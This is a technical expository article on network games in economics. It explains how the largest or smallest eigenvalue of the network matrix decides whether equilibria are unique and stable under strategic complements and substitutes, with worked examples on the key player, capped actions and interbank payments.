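# Eigenvalue conditions for unique and stable Nash equilibria in network games

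## Network games, best replies and eigenvalues

A network game models people, firms or other decision makers whose choices affect one another through the links of a network. Each player picks a level of some activity, such as hours of study, spending on research or output of a product. A player's payoff depends on their own level and on the levels of the players linked to them. Economists use these games to study peer effects in schools, crime, competition between firms and the private supply of public goods. Much of the mathematics is linear algebra, because the links can be written as a matrix.

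Analysts of such a game usually want to know whether it has one equilibrium or several, and whether play would return to an equilibrium after a small disturbance. The answers depend on feedback between players. When one player changes their choice, their neighbours respond, then the neighbours' neighbours respond, and part of the effect returns to the first player. The eigenvalues of the network's matrix measure this feedback. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted: The Key Player*, related the existence of a single equilibrium to the largest eigenvalue when linked players encourage each other. Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, found that the smallest eigenvalue matters instead when linked players discourage each other.

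### Players, links and equilibrium

The n players choose their actions simultaneously, and player i's action is a nonnegative number x_i. The adjacency matrix G records the links between players. Its entry g_ij is the weight of player j's action in player i's decision, and is zero if j does not influence i. The diagonal entries are all zero. In the simplest networks, every entry is 0 or 1 and links run both ways, so G is symmetric (g_ij = g_ji). *A variational inequality framework for network games* (Parise and Ozdaglar, 2017) uses weighted directed networks, where links can differ in strength and need not run both ways. For example, a pupil may copy a popular classmate who ignores the pupil. Player i's neighbours are the players whose actions matter to player i.

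A player's best reply is the action that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a list of actions, one for each player, in which every action is a best reply to the others. A game can have more than one equilibrium. Suppose two friends want to read the same book, which is easy to lend, and each would rather borrow it than buy it but would rather buy it than go without. Then it is an equilibrium for either friend to buy the book and the other to borrow it. *Games on Networks* (Jackson and Zenou, 2012) discusses the many-player version of this example, in which the number of possible sets of buyers in equilibrium depends on who is linked to whom.

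The friends' purchases are strategic substitutes, meaning that when one player does more, a linked player wants to do less. Gathering information and contributing to a local public good are also strategic substitutes. Actions are strategic complements when more by one player makes a linked player want to do more. Jackson and Zenou's examples include adopting a technology, smoking and criminal effort. Formally, they take the difference between the payoff from a higher action and the payoff from a lower one. The game has complements if this difference grows when the others do more, and substitutes if it shrinks.

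Both terms describe how a neighbour's action changes my incentives, not whether it benefits me. A neighbour who pays for street lighting makes me better off and less willing to pay for it myself. A rival firm that expands makes me worse off, and I cut back. Both are cases of substitutes, and the eigenvalue tests apply to them in the same way.

### From payoffs to a linear best reply

The standard starting point is a payoff that is quadratic in the player's own action:

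U_i = x̄_i x_i − ½ x_i² − δ x_i Σ_j g_ij x_j

The first term is the return to acting alone and the second is a cost that rises faster as the action grows. The third is the loss that neighbours' actions impose on each unit of i's own. The interaction strength δ is a positive number that sets the size of this loss. To find the best reply, take the gain from a small increase in x_i:

∂U_i/∂x_i = x̄_i − x_i − δ Σ_j g_ij x_j

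The payoff peaks where this expression is zero, which gives x_i = x̄_i − δ Σ_j g_ij x_j. If the neighbours do so much that the right-hand side is negative, every positive action loses money at the margin and the player stays at zero. Putting the two cases together:

x_i = max(0, x̄_i − δ Σ_j g_ij x_j)

Player i's target, x̄_i, is the action i would choose if all neighbours played 0. With a target of 1, δ = 0.4 and three neighbours with links of weight 1, the best reply is 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.4 if each neighbour plays 0.5. If each plays 1, the formula inside the bracket gives 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2, so the best reply is 0. A player is active if their equilibrium action is above zero.

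The interaction strength δ can differ from the coefficient on the interaction term in the payoff. Suppose a player earns 6x_i − x_i² − 0.8 x_i Σ_j g_ij x_j. The marginal gain is 6 − 2x_i − 0.8 Σ_j g_ij x_j. Setting it to zero and solving for x_i divides the other coefficients by 2, the curvature of the player's own cost, so the best reply is 3 − 0.4 Σ_j g_ij x_j and δ is 0.4. When players differ in curvature, Ballester and colleagues first divide each player's coefficients by that player's own curvature.

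Local public goods games lead to the same best reply. In the version that Bramoullé and colleagues use, player i gets a benefit b_i(x_i + δ Σ_j g_ij x_j) from their own contribution plus a fraction δ of their neighbours' contributions, and pays a constant cost κ_i per unit contributed. The benefit rises at a falling rate, so the player wants a fixed total x̄_i, at which the marginal benefit equals κ_i. The player contributes whatever part of this target the neighbours don't supply, or nothing if they supply all of it. For example, if a total y gives a benefit of 2 ln(1 + y) and each unit costs 1, the marginal benefit 2/(1 + y) equals 1 at y = 1, so the target is 1.

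Because the unit cost is constant, δ in this model equals the share of a neighbour's contribution that spills over. *Targeting Interventions in Networks* (Galeotti, Golub and Goyal, 2017) gives a similar public-good game in which the cost is ½x_i² and the loss from falling short of the ideal total has the same quadratic form. Players in that game make up part of any shortfall by contributing more and accept the rest, so a neighbour's unit changes the best reply by only half the physical spillover. The same spillover can therefore satisfy an eigenvalue condition in one model and violate it in the other.

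Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities and the market sets prices, is the third case. Let firm i receive the price a − s(x_i + 2δ Σ_j g_ij x_j) and pay d for each unit it makes, where a link means that two firms sell competing products. Profit is x_i times the price, less d x_i. Setting its derivative to zero gives

x_i = (a − d)/(2s) − δ Σ_j g_ij x_j

and the target is (a − d)/(2s), the output of a firm with no competitors. With a = 10, d = 4 and s = 1 the target is 3. The 2 in the price formula is there to cancel the 2 that comes from differentiating x_i². It also fixes the scale: two linked firms with identical products lower each other's price as much as their own, which means 2δ = 1, or δ = ½.

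These three games have different payoffs, but for the same targets, links and δ they have exactly the same equilibria. A list of actions is a Nash equilibrium when x_i equals i's best reply for every i, so payoffs affect the equilibria only through the best replies, which are the same in all three games. Bramoullé and colleagues describe the whole class of payoffs that lead to these best replies. A payoff belongs to this class if it is the sum of two parts. One part depends on x_i − x̄_i + δ Σ_j g_ij x_j and is highest when that quantity is zero. The other can be any function of the other players' actions, since player i cannot influence it.

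An analyst can therefore prove a result about equilibria for the easiest game in the class and apply it to the others. Stability results also carry over if players adjust towards their best replies. Welfare results do not, because the second part of the payoff can make a neighbour's action help or harm a player.

### The sign of the interaction

For complements the neighbours' actions enter with a plus:

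x_i = max(0, x̄_i + δ Σ_j g_ij x_j)

If all the targets are positive, the zero floor never binds here, because neighbours can only raise a player's best reply. From this point on, δ is positive, the entries of G are nonnegative unless stated otherwise, and the word "complements" or "substitutes" indicates the direction of neighbours' influence. In both cases, the best replies of active players can be written together as x = x̄ − Mx, where the interaction matrix M is δG for substitutes and −δG for complements.

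Readers of the original papers need to check the sign convention, because some papers put the sign in the strength parameter, some in the links and some in the formula itself. *Games Played on Networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2015), a survey chapter, uses a negative δ for complements. *Graphon games* (2018), which treats populations so large that players form a continuum, uses a positive parameter for complements. *Introduction to Network Games with Linear Best Responses* (Golub, 2018) covers only complements and so needs no convention. *United We Fall* (2024), on players connected by several layers of links at once, makes the links negative for complements.

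| Work | Where the sign sits | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballester and colleagues | cross-effect σ_ij in the payoff | σ_ij > 0 | σ_ij < 0 |
| Bramoullé and colleagues | links, in x̄_i − δ Σ g_ij x_j | g_ij < 0 | g_ij > 0 |
| Bramoullé and Kranton | product of δ and the link | δg_ij < 0 | δg_ij > 0 |
| Jackson and Zenou | form of the payoff; φ is positive throughout | term +φ g_ij a_i a_j | neighbours' actions inside a concave benefit |
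| Parise and Ozdaglar | K, in a − Kz | K ≤ 0 | K ≥ 0 |
| *Graphon games* | α, in αz + β | α > 0 | α < 0 |
| Galeotti and colleagues | β, in b_i + β Σ g_ij a_j | β > 0 | β < 0 |
| Golub | plus sign in the best reply | α > 0 | not covered |
| *United We Fall* | links | g_ij ≤ 0 | g_ij ≥ 0 |

A sign error leads to the wrong eigenvalue. Reversing the sign of a matrix reverses the sign of each eigenvalue, so the largest eigenvalue of −G is minus the smallest eigenvalue of G. A condition on the largest eigenvalue in one paper may therefore be the same as a condition on the smallest eigenvalue in another.

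### Eigenvalues as patterns of change

Imagine that every player changes their action a little, and write the changes as a list v. For each player, add up the changes of the neighbours, weighted by the links. The result is a new list, Gv, and as a rule it looks nothing like v. For some special patterns, though, the new list is the old one multiplied by a single number λ:

Gv = λv

Such a pattern is an eigenvector of G, and the number λ is its eigenvalue.

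Two players joined by one link of weight 1 illustrate this. If both go up by one unit, each player's neighbour changes by the same amount as the player does, so λ = 1. If one goes up by one unit and the other goes down by one, each player's neighbour changes by the opposite amount, so λ = −1.

A symmetric matrix for n players has n real eigenvalues (counting repeats) and n eigenvectors at right angles to one another. Any set of changes across the players is a weighted sum of these eigenvectors. Galeotti and colleagues use this fact to study how a planner should adjust players' incentives. They show that if the targets change in proportion to an eigenvector, the equilibrium actions change in proportion to the same eigenvector.

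The size of the rescaling is easy to work out. Let the targets in a game of complements change by v. Players first respond by v. Each then sees the neighbours' response, λv, and adds δλv. That addition prompts a further (δλ)²v, and so on. When δλ lies between −1 and 1 these rounds add up to

1 + δλ + (δλ)² + … = 1/(1 − δλ)

times the original change. For substitutes each round arrives with its sign reversed, and the total is 1/(1 + δλ). Both formulas assume that all players stay active, because a player stuck at zero passes nothing on.

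Under complements, the factor is greatest for the largest eigenvalue. Golub sets out the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which underlies the economic interpretation. In a network where influence can travel from any player to any other, the spectral radius ρ(G), the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue, is itself an eigenvalue, and all the entries of its eigenvector are positive. So the dangerous pattern under complements is everybody moving in the same direction. When one player does more, the neighbours are encouraged to do more, which encourages the first player further. With two linked players and δ = 0.5, the factor is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and both do twice what they would do alone. Jackson and Zenou call this factor a social multiplier.

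Under substitutes, players partly offset a general rise in activity, because each does less when the neighbours do more. For the two players, the factor is 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. Changes in opposite directions reinforce each other. When one player does more, the neighbour does less, which leads the first to do more still. Patterns in which neighbours move in opposite directions have negative eigenvalues, and the network most reinforces the pattern with the most negative one, λ_min(G). For the two players, λ_min(G) is −1, and the factor is again 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.

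Every network with at least one two-way link has both a positive and a negative eigenvalue, because the eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which are all zero in a network matrix.

Both cases depend on the smallest eigenvalue of I + M, where I is the identity matrix. This eigenvalue is 1 − δρ(G) for complements and 1 + δλ_min(G) for substitutes. While it is positive, every pattern of change has a finite response with the expected sign. As it approaches zero, the response to one pattern grows without limit.

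With two players, substitutes and targets of 1, the border is at δ = 1. There, each player wants to bring the pair's total to exactly 1, so any division of 1 between them is an equilibrium, such as 0.5 and 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, or 1 and 0. These infinitely many equilibria all lie along the seesaw pattern, in which one player does more and the other does less by the same amount. At δ = 0.5, the only equilibrium has both players at 2/3.

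### Two six-player networks

The number of links is a poor guide to how strong the seesaw can become. Bramoullé and colleagues illustrate this with two networks that share almost every simple statistic. Both have six players and nine links, and each player has three neighbours.

In the prism, players 1, 2 and 3 are all linked to one another, and so are players 4, 5 and 6. Three more links, 1–6, 2–5 and 3–4, join the two triangles. In the complete bipartite network, each player in {1, 2, 3} is linked to every player in {4, 5, 6}, and there are no links within either group.

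The prism has eigenvalues 3, 1, 0, 0, −2 and −2, and the complete bipartite network has eigenvalues 3, 0, 0, 0, 0 and −3. Each set sums to zero, as it must, and the squares of its eigenvalues sum to 18, twice the number of links.

The shared eigenvalue of 3 corresponds to the pattern in which every player goes up by one, because each player's three neighbours then also go up by one. The networks differ in their lowest eigenvalue, which is −3 in the bipartite network. It corresponds to the pattern in which one group goes up by one and the other goes down by one, so each player's three neighbours move the opposite way.

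No pattern does as well in the prism, because the members of a triangle cannot all move opposite to each other. In one of the best available patterns, players 1 and 5 go up by one, players 2 and 6 go down by one, and players 3 and 4 do not change. Player 1's neighbours are 2, 3 and 6, whose changes add up to −2. Player 3's neighbours are 1, 2 and 4, whose changes cancel. The same calculation for the other players shows that the neighbours' changes always add up to −2 times the player's own change.

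Now set every target to 1 and δ to 0.3, and compare.

| | Prism | Complete bipartite |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 3 | 3 |
| Smallest eigenvalue | −2 | −3 |
| Equilibrium action, complements | 10 | 10 |
| Greatest amplification, complements | 10 | 10 |
| Equilibrium action, substitutes | 0.526 | 0.526 |
| Greatest amplification, substitutes | 2.5 | 10 |

Under complements the two networks are indistinguishable by this measure, since each player settles at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Under substitutes they also share an equilibrium, 1/(1 + 0.9), but differ in sensitivity. Raising the targets of one bipartite group by 0.01 and lowering those of the other by 0.01 moves the first group's actions from 0.526 to 0.626 and the second's from 0.526 to 0.426, ten times the change in targets. In the prism the most damaging change of the same size per affected player moves actions by only 0.025. A regression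 on the number of friends, or a map coloured by number of links, would not show this difference.

### What to ask of a game first

The test uses the largest eigenvalue when actions are complements and the smallest when they are substitutes. Some games contain both. In the crime models that Bramoullé and colleagues analyse, a friend's offending makes it easier to offend, but more crime overall leaves less to steal. In such games each matrix entry carries its own sign, so results that require non-negative entries, such as the Perron–Frobenius theorem, no longer apply.

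It also matters whether the matrix is symmetric. Influence can be unequal even when friendship is mutual, as it often is. If pupils respond to the average of their friends, a pupil with two friends gives each a weight of 1/2, and a friend with five gives each a weight of 1/5. An asymmetric matrix can have complex eigenvalues, and then "the smallest eigenvalue" is not defined. Asymmetry can also rule out a potential function, which the proof of the smallest-eigenvalue test requires. A potential function is a single function that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes action. But if the weights differ only because some players are more responsive than others, rescaling can make the matrix symmetric.

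Finally, is there a ceiling on actions? Under substitutes it makes little difference, because nobody ever wants to exceed their own target. Under complements it can decide whether an equilibrium exists. Take two linked pupils with targets of one hour of study and δ = 1. Each wants to study one hour more than the other, and no pair of numbers satisfies both. A day has twenty-four hours, however, and with that limit the best reply becomes

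x_i = min(24, max(0, x̄_i + δ Σ_j g_ij x_j))

The game now has an equilibrium, in which both pupils study 24 hours a day. This prediction is absurd, which is a sign that the linear best reply is being applied outside the range where it describes how people behave.

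## Testing a game of complements with the largest eigenvalue

In a game of complements with positive targets x̄, a Nash equilibrium is a list of nonnegative actions x that solves x = x̄ + δGx. The test is whether δρ(G) is below 1, where δ is the interaction strength and ρ(G) is the spectral radius of the network, which equals its largest eigenvalue if the network is symmetric. If δρ(G) is below 1, the game has exactly one equilibrium. If it is 1 or more and the players' actions have no upper limit, the game has no equilibrium.

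### Why the test works

Suppose everyone starts at zero, and in each round all players choose their best reply to the previous round. They play x̄ in the first round, x̄ + δGx̄ in the second and x̄ + δGx̄ + δ²G²x̄ in the third. Each new term is the players' reaction to the latest change. As Golub explains, the (i, j) entry of Gᵏ is the total weight of all paths of k links from i to j, where a path's weight is the product of its links' weights. So δᵏGᵏx̄ is the influence that reaches each player from k steps away.

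The entries of Gᵏ grow roughly like ρ(G)ᵏ, so the entries of δᵏGᵏ shrink to zero when δρ(G) is below 1. Now multiply the sum of the first terms by I − δG. Everything in the middle cancels:

(I − δG)(I + δG + … + δᵏGᵏ) = I − δᵏ⁺¹Gᵏ⁺¹

The last term vanishes as k grows, which means that the infinite sum is the inverse of I − δG. The equilibrium is

x* = (I − δG)⁻¹x̄ = x̄ + δGx̄ + δ²G²x̄ + …

No term in this sum is negative, so every player does at least their target. The equilibrium is unique because an invertible system of linear equations has only one solution.

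Some players may have negative targets, meaning that even the first unit is not worth its cost to them when their neighbours do nothing. The zero floor can then bind, but the equilibrium is still unique. If x and y are both equilibria, then |x − y| ≤ δG|x − y|, because replacing negative numbers with zero never widens the gap between two numbers. Applying this inequality k times gives |x − y| ≤ δᵏGᵏ|x − y|, whose right-hand side shrinks to zero as k grows, so x = y. The same argument works when actions are capped.

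For the case δρ(G) ≥ 1, assume that the network is connected, in the sense that influence can travel from any player to any other. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem there are then positive weights q_i, one for each player, such that Σ_i q_i g_ij = ρ(G)q_j for every j. If x were an equilibrium, adding up the best replies with these weights would give

Σ q_i x_i = Σ q_i x̄_i + δρ(G) Σ q_i x_i

When the targets are positive, the first sum on the right is positive and the second term is at least as large as the left-hand side, so no list of nonnegative actions can satisfy this equation. In a connected network, the same is true if at least one target is positive and none is negative, because the feedback reaches everybody.

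Both six-player networks have a spectral radius of 3, so the border is at δ = 1/3. With targets of 1, each round's increase is 0.9 times the previous one at δ = 0.3 and 1.2 times at δ = 0.4. Every player's action in both networks changes as follows.

| Round | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 26.0 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 186.7 |
| Limit | 10 | none |

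A program that solves the linear equations can hide the failure, because the matrix I − δG still has an inverse at δ = 0.4 and the program returns an action of −5 for each player. Negative actions in a game of complements with positive targets are a sign that δρ(G) exceeds 1.

Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *Provision of Public Goods on Networks*, proved that, without a cap, an equilibrium exists for every possible list of targets exactly when the game passes the spectral-radius test. A game that fails the test can still have equilibria for some targets. In their example, two linked players each have a target of 1, and δ = 2. Each wants to do one unit more than twice what the other does, so no equilibrium exists. If both targets are −1 instead, the game has two equilibria: neither player acts, or both play 1, since −1 + 2 × 1 = 1.

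### Bonacich centrality

When all targets equal 1, the equilibrium action of player i is the sum of row i of (I − δG)⁻¹. Sociologists call this sum the player's Bonacich centrality. It counts all paths that start at i, including those that double back, and gives a path of k links the weight δᵏ, so the path of length zero counts as 1. Bramoullé and Kranton use a version that leaves out this path and divides the remaining sum by δ, so their figures differ from those below, but the ranking of players is the same.

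For three players in a line, the largest eigenvalue is √2, or about 1.41, so the border is at δ = 1/√2, or about 0.71. At δ = 0.5, the centralities along the line are 3, 4 and 3. These are equilibrium actions because the middle player's best reply is 1 + 0.5 × (3 + 3) = 4 and each end player's is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.

At δ = 0.7, just below the border, the actions are 85, 120 and 85. The ratio between the middle and the ends is now almost exactly √2, the ratio in the eigenvector of the largest eigenvalue. Golub states the general result that, as δρ(G) approaches 1, actions grow in proportion to 1/(1 − δρ(G)) and their relative sizes approach those in the eigenvector, whatever the targets. A small error in an estimate of δ therefore changes the predicted actions far more near the border than well below it.

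Actions can stay bounded if the targets shrink at the same time. In Golub's coordination game, each player wants to match a weighted average of their own ideal action y_i, with weight 1 − δ, and their neighbours' average action, with weight δ. Each player's link weights sum to 1, so ρ(G) = 1, and the targets are (1 − δ)y_i. As δ rises to 1, the equilibrium approaches a single common action, which is an average of the players' ideal actions. At δ = 1, the targets are zero and any common action is an equilibrium.

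### Local complements and general competition

Many games combine encouragement between friends with competition among everybody. Ballester and colleagues allow for both by splitting the cross-effects into parts. Player i's payoff is αx_i + ½σx_i² + Σ_j σ_ij x_i x_j, where σ is negative and σ_ij can have either sign. Look for the lowest σ_ij among all pairs. If it is negative, call its size γ; if not, set γ to zero. Next let λ be the highest σ_ij plus γ, and define

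g_ij = (σ_ij + γ)/λ

which lies between 0 and 1. Finally set β = −σ − γ, which must be positive, so own concavity has to exceed the strongest substitution between any two players. The whole table of second derivatives is now −βI − γU + λG, where U is a matrix of ones. The first term is own concavity, the second is a substitutability that is the same for all pairs, and the third is a network of relative complementarities. Two players with g_ij = 0 are the strongest substitutes in the game when γ is positive.

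For example, suppose player 2 is friends with players 1 and 3, who are rivals. Let σ = −1, σ_12 = σ_23 = 0.2 and σ_13 = −0.2. Then γ = 0.2, λ = 0.4 and β = 0.8, and G is a line with player 2 in the middle.

Theorem 1 of the paper states that if

β > λμ₁(G)

where μ₁(G) is the largest eigenvalue, the game has a unique equilibrium, in which everyone is active and

x_i = αb_i/(β + γb)

Here b_i is the Bonacich centrality of player i, with λ/β in place of δ, and b is the sum of all centralities. The condition holds in the example because 0.8 exceeds 0.4 × 1.41 = 0.57. The ratio λ/β is 0.5, so the centralities are again 3, 4 and 3, and b is 10. With α = 1.4, the formula gives actions of 1.5, 2 and 1.5.

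The condition does not contain γ, and the first-order conditions explain why. With X for the total of all actions, they become

β(I − (λ/β)G)x = (α − γX)1

where 1 stands for a list of ones. General competition lowers the return to acting by γX for everyone alike, which scales all actions down by the same factor and leaves their ratios unchanged. Ballester and colleagues also rule out equilibria with inactive players. The active players would form a smaller network, whose largest eigenvalue cannot exceed that of the full one, so the same formula would apply to them. An inactive player would face the same general competition as the active ones and at least as much encouragement as someone without any friends, and would want to join in.

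If γ is zero, λ/β equals δ, α/β equals the common target, and the theorem reduces to the test above. If γ is positive, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, which matters most for games of substitutes.

The proof does not require G to be symmetric. For directed networks, Ballester and colleagues replace μ₁(G) with the spectral radius ρ(G), which can be much smaller than the number of links suggests when influence runs one way. If the only link is one pupil copying another, G has a single nonzero entry and ρ(G) = 0. The condition then holds for any δ, because feedback requires a cycle of influence and this network has none.

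A corollary replaces the largest eigenvalue with a count of links. In a connected network where each link has weight 1, the equilibrium is unique if β exceeds λ√(g + n − 1), where g is twice the number of links. For the prism, the square root is √23, or about 4.8, while the largest eigenvalue is 3. The corollary therefore guarantees a unique equilibrium only up to δ = 0.21, well below the exact limit of 0.33.

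### What more links do

Theorem 2 compares two symmetric games that both satisfy the eigenvalue condition. If no cross-effect is lower in the second game and at least one is higher, total activity is higher in the second. The proof rests on one identity. Write x for the first equilibrium and x′ for the second, with totals X and X′. Then

α(X′ − X) = Σ_i Σ_j (σ′_ij − σ_ij) x′_i x_j

and the right-hand side is positive because everyone is active in both.

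With pure complements, targets of 1 and δ = 0.4, the actions on the three-player line are 2.06, 2.65 and 2.06, a total of 6.8. Adding a link between players 1 and 3 turns the line into a triangle, in which everyone plays 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 and the total is 15. Player 2's action almost doubles, although player 2 has no new link.

Requiring both games to satisfy the condition restricts the theorem. At δ = 0.5, for example, the line has an equilibrium, but the triangle, whose largest eigenvalue is 2, has none. The theorem also applies only to the total. When γ is positive, a new link raises general competition, so a player far from it may cut back.

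### The key player

Suppose the actions are crimes and the authorities can remove one player from the network. Removal has a direct effect, the loss of that player's own activity, and an indirect effect, because the remaining players lose encouragement. Ballester and colleagues define the key player as the one whose removal lowers total activity the most. Their measure is the player's intercentrality:

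c_i = b_i²/m_ii

where m_ii is the ith diagonal entry of (I − aG)⁻¹ and a is the decay factor, λ/β. This entry counts the weighted paths that start and end at i.

The formula gives the weighted count of paths that disappear when i is removed. A path from j to k through i is a path from j to i followed by one from i to k. Multiplying the weighted counts of the two parts, m_ji and m_ik, counts some paths more than once, since a loop that begins and ends at i can belong to either part. Dividing by m_ii corrects for this. Summing over all j and k gives b_i × b_i/m_ii in a symmetric network. In a directed network, one of the two factors b_i becomes the weighted count of paths that end at i.

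On the three-player line with a = 0.5, m_22 is 2 and the middle player's intercentrality is 16/2 = 8. Removing that player leaves two isolated players who play 1 each, so total activity falls from 10 to 2, which matches the intercentrality of 8. An end player has intercentrality 9/1.5 = 6, and removing one leaves a linked pair who play 2 each, so total activity falls by 6.

Under the eigenvalue condition, the key player is the one with the highest intercentrality (Theorem 3). The theorem assumes that removing a player leaves β, γ and λ unchanged. An example with eleven players shows that the key player need not be the most active one. Player 1 connects two groups of five by linking to two members of each, and everyone within a group is linked to everyone else in it.

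| Player | Links | b_i, a = 0.1 | c_i, a = 0.1 | b_i, a = 0.2 | c_i, a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 4 | 1.75 | 2.92 | 8.33 | 41.67 |
| Player 1's four contacts | 5 | 1.88 | 3.28 | 9.17 | 40.33 |
| The other six | 4 | 1.72 | 2.79 | 7.78 | 32.67 |

The four contacts are the most active players at both values of a. At a = 0.1 each is also a key player, because long paths have little weight and the contacts have the most links. At a = 0.2 the key player is player 1. Many paths that start at a contact return to it through its tight group, so m_ii is 2.08 for a contact and only 1.67 for player 1. Removing player 1 separates the groups and everyone left plays 5, so the total falls from 91.7 to 50.

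A footnote in the paper gives 0.213 as the highest admissible a for this example. The network that reproduces the published table has a largest eigenvalue of 4.40, which makes the limit 0.227. The two values of a in the table are below both limits.

When the authorities can remove two players, picking targets one at a time can miss the best pair. At a = 0.2, this method would remove player 1 and then one of player 1's contacts, leaving a total of 35. Ballester and colleagues find that the best pair is two of player 1's contacts, one from each group, whose removal leaves a total of 24.4.

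The best player to choose also depends on what the policy does. In a symmetric network, lowering one player's target by one unit, without removing the player, reduces total activity by that player's Bonacich centrality. Golub calls this effect the player's "keyness". At a = 0.2, total activity falls most when the policy lowers the target of one of the contacts, but if the policy removes a player, it falls most when that is player 1.

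### Games with a cap on actions

If every action is capped at L, such as the 24 hours in a pupil's day, an equilibrium exists however strong the interaction. Bramoullé and Kranton note that best replies are continuous and keep every action between 0 and L, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem applies, including on directed networks.

*Network Games under Strategic Complementarities*, a 2012 working paper by Belhaj, Bramoullé and Deroïan, states that a game of complements with linear best replies and a cap always has a unique equilibrium. Their 2014 article of the same title covers all concave best replies and some that are not concave. Massai, Como and Fagnani (2019), in *Equilibria and Systemic Risk in Saturated Networks*, point out that the result requires strictly positive targets. One might instead expect strong complements with a cap to produce several equilibria, one with high activity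 and one with low, and Massai and colleagues quote earlier work according to which multiple equilibria "will certainly emerge" in the classroom.

A short argument for the linear case shows where each assumption enters. Let x and y be two equilibria. With positive targets all actions are positive, so there is a largest number t, no greater than 1, for which every y_i is at least t times x_i. Suppose t is below 1. Then some player i has y_i = tx_i exactly. But this player's neighbours play at least t times as much in y as in x, so

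y_i ≥ min(L, x̄_i + tδ Σ_j g_ij x_j) > t × min(L, x̄_i + δ Σ_j g_ij x_j) = tx_i

which is a contradiction. The strict inequality holds because L is larger than tL and x̄_i is larger than tx̄_i. Hence t = 1 and y is at least as large as x. Exchanging the roles of x and y shows that they are equal. The size of δ plays no part in the argument. What does the work is concavity: scaling down the neighbours' actions by some proportion lowers a player's best reply by a smaller proportion.

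The strict inequality can fail when the target is zero. Kennan (2001), in *Uniqueness of Positive Fixed Points for Increasing Concave Functions on Rn*, gives the square root as the model case. It is increasing and strictly concave, and its fixed points are 0 and 1. Concavity allows at most one positive solution, but excluding the solution at zero requires a positive target.

The prism at δ = 0.4 with L = 5 illustrates both cases. Massai and colleagues describe a method in which all players start at 0 and repeatedly play best replies, then do the same starting from the cap. The first sequence rises to the lowest equilibrium and the second falls to the highest, so the equilibrium is unique if both sequences converge to the same point.

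With a target of 1, the first sequence is 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5. The second stays at 5, because each player would like to play 1 + 0.4 × 15 = 7, which is above the cap. The only equilibrium has everyone at 5. With a target of 0, the first sequence stays at 0 and the second still stays at 5, since 0.4 × 15 = 6 is also above the cap. These are the only two equilibria, because if any player is active then all are, and the least active player would want to play at least 1.2 times their current action unless already at the cap.

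With a target of 1, as with the pupils who study 24 hours a day, the unique equilibrium merely reproduces the cap.

Belhaj and colleagues found that caps can also stop a shock from reaching the whole network. In the three-player line with δ = 0.5, targets of 1 and a cap of 3.5, the middle player would like to play 3.75 but stops at 3.5, and the end players each play 2.75. If player 1's target rises by 0.1, player 1 plays 0.1 more and nobody else changes. Without the cap, player 1 would play 0.15 more, and player 3, at the far end, would play 0.05 more.

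A more central player may also do less than a less central one when there is a cap. According to Bramoullé and Kranton, a weaker ranking still holds. If two players have the same target and one has all of the other's neighbours and perhaps more, that player does at least as much as the other.

### Zero and negative targets

Massai and colleagues use the term "saturated network" for a network with linear responses, a floor and caps. Their main application is payments between banks. Each bank pays its creditors from its outside assets and what other banks pay it, up to the amount it owes, which is the cap. The target can be negative because a bank may owe outsiders more than its outside assets are worth. The equations are the same as in the capped game.

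If δρ(G) is below 1, the equilibrium is unique whatever the targets. At δρ(G) = 1, Massai and colleagues give an exact condition for connected networks. There is more than one equilibrium if and only if both of the following hold:

Σ q_i x̄_i = 0

min_i(ν_i/p_i) + min_i((L_i − ν_i)/p_i) > 0

The q_i are the weights from the proof that no equilibrium exists, p is the positive eigenvector with Gp = ρ(G)p, and ν is any solution of ν = x̄ + δGν, ignoring the floor and the caps. If the targets weighted by q_i sum to zero and the line ν + tp passes through the interior of the permitted range, the equilibria are the points of the line within that range.

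For example, consider the complete bipartite network with δ = 1/3 and L = 5. If one group has targets of 1 and the other has targets of −1, the targets sum to zero, and the equations only require the first group to play one unit more than the second. Every pair of actions with this gap, from (1, 0) to (5, 4), is an equilibrium. If the targets are 6 and −6, they still sum to zero, but the gap would have to be 6, which is impossible when actions lie between 0 and 5. The equilibrium is then unique, with the first group at 5 and the second at 0.

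When some players in a network cannot influence others, even indirectly, Massai and colleagues split the network into groups whose members all influence one another, directly or indirectly. They solve the groups in order, starting with those that no outsider influences, and apply the condition to each group whose own largest eigenvalue is at the border.

When δρ(G) = 1, multiple equilibria form a continuous segment, but when δρ(G) exceeds 1, they can be isolated points. The prism with L = 5 and the same target for every player illustrates all the cases. The table lists the equilibria in which all six players choose the same action.

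| Target | δ = 0.3 | δ = 1/3 | δ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | anything from 0 to 5 | 0 or 5 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0, 2.5 or 5 |

Targets rarely balance exactly, and Massai and colleagues prove that the targets with several equilibria have measure zero when δρ(G) ≤ 1. These targets still matter because the equilibrium jumps when the target moves from one side of them to the other. In the prism at δ = 1/3, everyone plays 0 if the target is −0.01 and 5 if it is 0.01. For banks near such a jump, a small loss of outside assets can turn full payment into widespread default.

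## Testing a game of substitutes with the smallest eigenvalue

A game of substitutes on a symmetric network has exactly one equilibrium, whatever the targets, if δ|λ_min(G)| is below 1, where λ_min(G) is the network's smallest eigenvalue. If δ|λ_min(G)| is 1 or more, the game still has an equilibrium but may have several.

The zero floor matters more with substitutes than with complements. Neighbours' actions lower a player's best reply, so some players may choose zero in equilibrium even when all targets are positive, and it is not obvious in advance which ones. Bramoullé and colleagues avoid this difficulty by turning the search for equilibria into a maximisation problem.

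### The potential function

With the quadratic payoffs U_i = x̄_i x_i − ½ x_i² − δ x_i Σ_j g_ij x_j, the game has the potential function

φ(x) = xᵀx̄ − ½xᵀ(I + δG)x

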